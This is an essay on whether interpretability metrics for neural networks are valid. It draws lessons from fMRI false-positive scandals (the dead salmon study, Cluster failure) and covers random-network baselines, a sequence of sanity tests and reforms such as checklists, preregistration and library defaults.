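With a correlation of 0.3, a field would make many mistakes but still improve on average over many comparisons. With a correlation of zero, it would publish new record scores just as often but would not improve on average. The argument for shared imperfect metrics therefore depends on knowing that the correlation is above zero, which takes at least some testing. The correlation may also shrink once people start designing methods to score well on the metric.

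Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss three objections to their position. One is that many existing methods are too misleading to build foundations on, so researchers should discard them and try new ones. They reply that foundations don't have to be theorems about old methods, and can be goals and evaluations that future methods have to meet. Another objection is that quick methods are useful to practitioners now, while theory may take years. They accept this but consider a focus on quick methods shortsighted if it crowds out the slower work.

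The third objection Moshkovitz and colleagues consider is that interpretability might develop the way deep learning did. People found deep learning architectures and training methods that worked long before anyone could explain them. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in interpretability. Deep learning researchers could measure whether a method made predictions more accurate, so they could tell good methods from bad ones without a theory. Interpretability has no equivalent measure, so Moshkovitz and colleagues expect more ad hoc methods to add to the confusion.

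This reply is convincing for attribution maps on natural photos, where nobody knows the correct map and the metrics used to grade maps disagree. It is weaker where researchers can create a signal, for example by planting a shortcut in the training data or testing whether an explanation predicts the effect of an edit. Ad hoc methods can then compete much as they did in deep learning.

The paper's critique is also narrower than its title suggests. It mainly targets methods that claim to be useful to developers, experts or other users, and sets aside research on model internals that seeks scientific understanding. That exempts much of the work on circuits and SAEs, although the abstract names SAEs among the techniques whose explanations rarely influence real work. The respondents were more positive, and 76.5% reported that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. But people who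 had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and a user can feel helped by an explanation that is wrong.

### Metrics that people replaced

Researchers sometimes replace a metric because it failed a validity test, but they also have other reasons. EleutherAI switched from simulation to detection and fuzzing largely to save money, and Mueller and colleagues split circuit faithfulness into two metrics to clear up an ambiguity.

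In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority after a failed test. This is the clearest example of such a retreat, though it involved a whole method rather than a single metric. Other people evidently didn't follow, since SAELens downloads grew almost fivefold over the next year or so. They may have had different uses in mind, such as exploring what a model has learned, and a test of classifiers provides little evidence about those uses.

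Several of the replacements were software at least as easy to use as what came before. Detection needs only yes-or-no answers, and SacreBLEU saved translation researchers from having to prepare the reference texts. Parallel analysis did better than the eigenvalue rule in tests as early as 1986, but psychologists who relied on SPSS had to find extra code to run it.

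## How can an invalid metric be caught before it spreads?

Brain imaging researchers had a similar problem some years earlier, when standard software kept reporting brain activity where there was none. Their experience gives some evidence about which checks work and which remedies people adopt.

### A dead salmon and three software packages

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They showed the fish 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each of the scan's 8,064 voxels (small blocks of volume) for a difference between photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, and several formed a cluster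 inside the salmon's brain cavity.

About one voxel in a thousand passes that threshold by chance, so noise alone should produce around eight false positives in the salmon scan and about 130 in a typical human scan, which has 130,000 voxels. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels remained significant, even at a very lenient threshold. The salmon result is therefore evidence against uncorrected analyses rather than fMRI itself.

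A correction can also fail if its assumptions are wrong. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on scans of healthy people at rest. They ran about 3 million analyses on random groups of these scans, as if the people had been doing a task at set times. Any significant result was therefore a false positive, and with the usual settings only 5% of analyses should have had one.

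Testing each voxel separately kept errors below 5%. But most researchers used cluster inference, which keeps the voxels above a first threshold and then checks whether any clump is larger than chance would produce. The preprint *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015) reported that with a first threshold of p = 0.01, up to 60% of analyses had a false positive. In real scans, the similarity between voxels falls off more slowly with distance than the software packages assumed, so large clumps are more common by chance. A permutation test, which shuffles the data to find out how large chance clumps get, mostly had the correct error rate. In one real experiment, a cluster's p-value was 0.018 with FSL's formula and 0.249 with the permutation test.

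Eklund and colleagues also found a 15-year-old bug in AFNI's cluster tool that made p-values too low. They tested a popular rule that nobody had derived, too. The rule counted a clump as real if at least 10 of its voxels passed a threshold of p = 0.001. With nearly all the tools, it produced at least one false clump in 50% to 90% of analyses.

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that cluster inference fails only with a lenient first threshold, and that this was already well known. If so, specialists knew about the problem while FSL used such a threshold by default.

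The critics wrongly implied that their findings affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), one of them regretted that number and estimated that about 3,500 papers had used cluster inference with the worst setting and another 13,000 had not corrected for multiple tests. These papers aren't necessarily wrong, because a strong effect can survive a better analysis.

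### What changed in brain imaging

The software changed fairly quickly. AFNI's developers fixed the bug in May 2015 and later added an option with more realistic assumptions. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) reports that users of all three packages could by then run permutation tests, although SPM users needed an add-on.

Researchers' habits are harder to assess. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 papers from 2017 and found that only 4.4% reported uncorrected results. An earlier survey of papers from 2007 to 2012 had found 41%, but another, limited to leading journals in 2010 and 2011, had found only 6%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from differences in which journals the surveys covered.

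The table shows how many studies that used cluster inference set the first threshold at 0.001 or stricter. I calculated the older figures from counts published by NISOx and took the newer ones from Yeung.

| Package | Default at the time | Studies from 2010–2011 | Studies from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 74% | 71% |
| AFNI | None | 26% | 38% |
| FSL | 0.01 | 21% | 23% |

Two journals published guidelines on thresholds in 2016, but most FSL users still chose a lenient threshold. Yeung concludes that practice hadn't changed since the early 2010s, though AFNI users may have improved somewhat. The survey came too early to measure the full effect of *Cluster failure*. Yeung searched for papers in July 2017, about a year after *Cluster failure* appeared, and many of the surveyed researchers had probably analyzed their data before it was published.

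Later studies can mix old and new practices. For example, *Progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in Alzheimer's disease* used AFNI's more realistic option and a main threshold of 0.001, but added a second analysis at 0.01.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks. It defines a dead salmon as an explanation produced by a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

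Its demonstration used a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the researchers averaged each sentence's token vectors and found the main directions in which these averages varied. Several directions correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. These correlations resemble the salmon's voxels, and the researchers expect that correcting for multiple tests would remove them.

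Their other result, that a probe predicted the label better than chance, is harder to dismiss. An average of random token vectors still depends on which words a sentence contains, and words like "dull" help predict the label. The probe probably found real information, but the network hadn't learned any of it.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error:** The result depends on the random seed or the sample, or it is the one lucky result among many tests.
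- **Misspecification:** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. For example, no single label fits a neuron that responds to snow at high activations and dogs at low ones.
- **Non-identifiability:** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** A researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, such as reporting a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model uses the information.

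The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem. But mismatch seems to matter at least as much for commonly used metrics. For example, people read attention weights as a measure of importance.

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, in the way that a poll estimates how a country will vote. Researchers would first specify which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

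L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

Here D is the chosen measure of error. If even the lowest achievable L is high, the explanations are misspecified. If several explanations tie for the lowest L, the researcher should report all of them.

One example in the paper is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. As with the two interchangeable heads described earlier, either unit is enough on its own, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is right. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Once the tests include such interventions on both units, only the circuit with both A and B predicts every output correctly. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would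 distinguish the rival explanations.

### Comparing with random networks

To deal with dead salmons specifically, the paper proposes a test. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on a number of random ones, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If the trained network is really no different from the random ones, p will be 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time.

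Suppose a probe predicts whether a review is positive with 0.88 accuracy, where guessing would get 0.50. If probes on 20 random networks average 0.80, training has added only 0.08 of the 0.38 gain over guessing. Whether that 0.08 could be luck depends on how much the random networks vary. The p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none of them reaches 0.88, and 3/21 (about 0.14) if two do. A low p-value doesn't mean the difference is large. With 100 random networks that average 0.80 and all score below 0.88, p would be about 0.01, but the gain from training would still be only 0.08.

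The researchers tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment in BERT:** Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random networks.
- **Grammatical categories in BERT:** Only the middle layers were significantly better than random networks.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M:** The researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the later layers. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than the random ones, but by much less than they were better than guessing.

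### Six tests in order of cost

Researchers have several other tests to choose from. The order below is approximate, because the cost depends on the metric.

| Test | What it can catch | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that ignores the content | Giveaways in the test items | Rescoring existing items |
| Deliberately spoiled explanation | A score that hardly depends on the explanation | Rescoring existing items |
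| Randomized baseline | A score that hardly depends on what the network learned | Rerunning the analysis on random networks |
| Repetition under arbitrary changes | An unreliable score | Rerunning the analysis with new samples or settings |
| Model with built-in answers | Wrong results where the right one is known | Building or adapting a model |
| Prediction of a new result | An explanation that fits only the data it came from | A new experiment for each claim |

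To see how they work together, imagine that a researcher wants to find out which of a model's 144 attention heads it relies on to handle negation in film reviews. The researcher invents a "negation score", the average share of a head's attention that falls on the word "not". Head 7 comes first with 0.74. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The researcher tests the metric with a rule that ignores the sentences' content. In the researcher's ten-word test sentences, "not" is always the fourth word. A rule that always picks the fourth word would score 1.00, so a head that attends only to that position could do well too. The researcher then writes new sentences in which "not" is equally common in all ten positions. The rule's score falls to 0.10, while head 7 scores 0.60. Chen exposed the same kind of weakness in fuzzing scores with a rule that counted marked words.

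To test the metric on a **deliberately spoiled explanation**, the researcher replaces "not" with another word chosen at random from each sentence and recalculates the score. The other nine words share the remaining 0.40 of the attention, so the average score is about 0.04. The metric clearly depends on which word the explanation names. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests work on the same principle.

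The researcher chose head 7 because it scored highest of 144, so the randomized baseline should be the highest score among the 144 heads in each random network. Comparing head 7 with an average random head would repeat the error shown in the dead salmon study, which is failing to correct for multiple comparisons. In 20 random networks, the highest scores range from 0.12 to 0.31. Head 7 scores above all of them, which gives p = 1/21.

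**Repetition under arbitrary changes.** Across ten new samples of sentences, some with "never" instead of "not", head 7 always ranks first, scoring between 0.55 and 0.64. Other metrics have failed this test, including the simulation scores that van der Ben and colleagues studied. Lee and colleagues describe an SAE feature for refusing requests, which researchers had identified from chat-formatted text. The feature failed to generalize to ordinary web text in the same model.

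Researchers can test a metric on a model whose workings they already know. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the user knows what each part does. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers that researchers trained to carry out known algorithms in known parts, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's are. Our researcher builds a model in which two heads attend to "not", but one has value vectors of zero and so contributes nothing. The metric fails because it gives both heads a score of 0.90. The researcher fixes it by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector.

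**Prediction of a new result.** The revised score still ranks head 7 first in the original model. If the model relies on this head for negation, disabling it should change the model's predictions for many reviews that contain "not" and few others. Before running the test, the researcher writes down that they expect at least 50 changes in 100 reviews with "not", but only 4 predictions change. A second head carries the same information, and disabling both heads changes 71. The revised score can find heads that carry information about negation, but it doesn't show that the model relies on any one of them.

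It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a metric that fails one of them doesn't need the rest. But someone who stopped after the first four tests would have published an invalid metric with a significant p-value and good reliability.

### Why passing is not proof

All these tests are sanity checks, and an invalid metric can pass any of them. Pure noise can pass a randomization test, as critics of Adebayo and colleagues pointed out for attribution maps.

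Failing isn't always proof either, because random networks can carry real information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this in its test on grammatical categories, where much of the information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A trained layer that does no better than a random one may still contain the information, but there is no evidence that it added any.

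A baseline can also be too weak. In the test on locations, the trained token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in where places are, and about 38% was still explained after random layers had processed them. If the researchers had randomized the embeddings too, most of that information would presumably have disappeared. Every trained layer would then have looked good by comparison, even one that only passed on what was in the embeddings.

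A baseline can be too strong as well, as with the partly frozen SAEs, which could still learn quite a lot. The right choice depends on the claim:

- Randomizing a single block of layers tests whether the result depends on that block.
- Rotating the activations at random keeps all their information but mixes the neurons together, which tests claims about individual neurons.
- A partly trained network can show when during training a result appears.
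- Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could do as well with meaningless ones.

Brain imaging researchers had the same argument about scans of people at rest. Slotnick objected that a resting brain is still active, so some of the "false" positives might be real. *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017), by the *Cluster failure* team, replied that mental activity would matter only if it happened at the same times in different people. The team had also randomly split people who did the same task into two groups, where no real difference should exist, and found the same error rates.

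The critics still had a point about part of the data. In the 2018 follow-up, Eklund and colleagues found signals from a large vein in the same place in many people's scans from one site. These real signals in the baseline had raised the permutation test's error rate when it looked for activity in a single group. Cleaning the data brought that rate down to the expected 5%, but FSL's standard method still produced too many false positives, so the main criticism of the software held.

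Models with built-in answers have a different weakness, which is that forcing a model to learn a particular algorithm may make it unlike the models people want to understand. Researchers force the algorithm because they can't be sure which one a normally trained model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues' results on implanted quirks suggest that this mismatch matters in practice. A metric that fails on a model with known answers has a serious problem, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on an ordinary model.

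### Do checklists, preregistration or library changes work?

A good test doesn't help much if nobody runs it, so people have proposed rules for journals, conferences and software libraries. There is little direct evidence that any of these rules work in interpretability, and the evidence from brain imaging is indirect.

**Reporting checklists.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state what they are explaining, how well the explanation fits, how uncertain it is, which baselines they used, and which rival explanations remain. This seems useful to readers, but researchers can meet such a request without justifying much. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* found that 152 of 225 papers cited that article to justify their statistical threshold. Only 30 of the 152 used the thresholds it recommended, and none of those 30 matched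 both the voxel size and the smoothing that the recommendation assumed. A checklist should therefore ask for a result, such as the score of a random network, and not just a reason or a reference.

Lin and Liu propose rules for disclosing the assumptions behind causal claims. Following these rules would take almost no effort and would help critics see what to test. But agreement between Lin and Liu's own coders was low, which suggests that the rules may be hard to enforce.

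Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. This would make it harder to try ten fill values in a deletion test and report only the one that favors a new method. It wouldn't make an invalid metric valid. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends preregistration, along with other reforms from psychology, but presents no evidence about its effects on interpretability research. Chen preregistered a test of a counting rule on 500 new SAE features, which shows that preregistration is at least practical.

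A conference could create a replication track for papers that retest existing metrics, including papers that find nothing wrong. This would address the shortage of routine checks, though I know of no study of whether such a track changes which metrics people use. Replications also depend on shared data and code. Eklund and colleagues report that several groups used the same public scans and scripts to reproduce and extend some of their results. Nobody can repeat the analysis in most of the older studies that used the problematic threshold, because the researchers didn't share their data.

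**Warnings and required tests in libraries.** Changing the software looks more promising than publishing advice. After years of warnings, SPM users still met the stricter standard far more often than FSL users, and the main visible difference between the packages was the default. Their users may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that a new default would have changed FSL users' habits. A default also reaches people who never read the guidelines, while users have to read and act on a warning like the one in BertViz's documentation.

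An interpretability library could run a randomized baseline automatically and print the result next to every score. This would take little compute for a probe, because researchers don't have to retrain the network they are studying, and 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. For an SAE, it could mean training 20 more SAEs. As a compromise, the library could use just one random network. The lowest possible p-value would then be 1/2, but a random model that scored almost as high as the trained one would still be an obvious warning sign.

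A required test could become entrenched too. If every new metric has to beat a random-network baseline, researchers will probably develop metrics that do so easily, whether or not those metrics measure the right thing. Libraries should let users choose among several baselines, and maintainers should replace a test once people find ways to pass it with an invalid metric.

### The cost to exploratory work

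*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory research, because its purpose is to come up with hypotheses, not to test them. This seems right. A researcher who looks through 50 attention heads for ideas shouldn't have to run six tests on each, and a wrong idea does little harm if the next experiment exposes it.

Strict rules can also hide real effects. Researchers rarely apply the strictest correction to individual voxels, because it misses too much. One of the two sets of guidelines from 2016 even suggested that some small studies use a more lenient threshold to miss fewer effects. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) object to the usual practice of leaving everything below the threshold out of brain images. In one example, the standard image shows a single active area on the right side of the brain. Adding the weaker results in fainter colors shows similar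 but weaker activity on the left, so the response looks much less one-sided.

Interpretability researchers could clearly label features or heads that fail a baseline comparison and publish them instead of deleting them. This would preserve ideas that a better test might later confirm.

Exploratory results are sometimes treated as established in later work. Vig presented one head's attention pattern as a reason to suspect gender bias, but a later paper could easily cite the same pattern as evidence of that bias. It would help if authors labeled exploratory findings as exploratory in the abstract, where people who cite them are most likely to look.

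The amount of testing should also depend on how a metric will be used. A researcher who uses it privately to look for ideas doesn't need to test it. A published claim about a model should come with at least the tests that take little work, and a metric that a library offers for ranking methods should also be tested on models with known answers. Building those models takes more work, but the library's developers need to do it only once for a metric that thousands of people may use.
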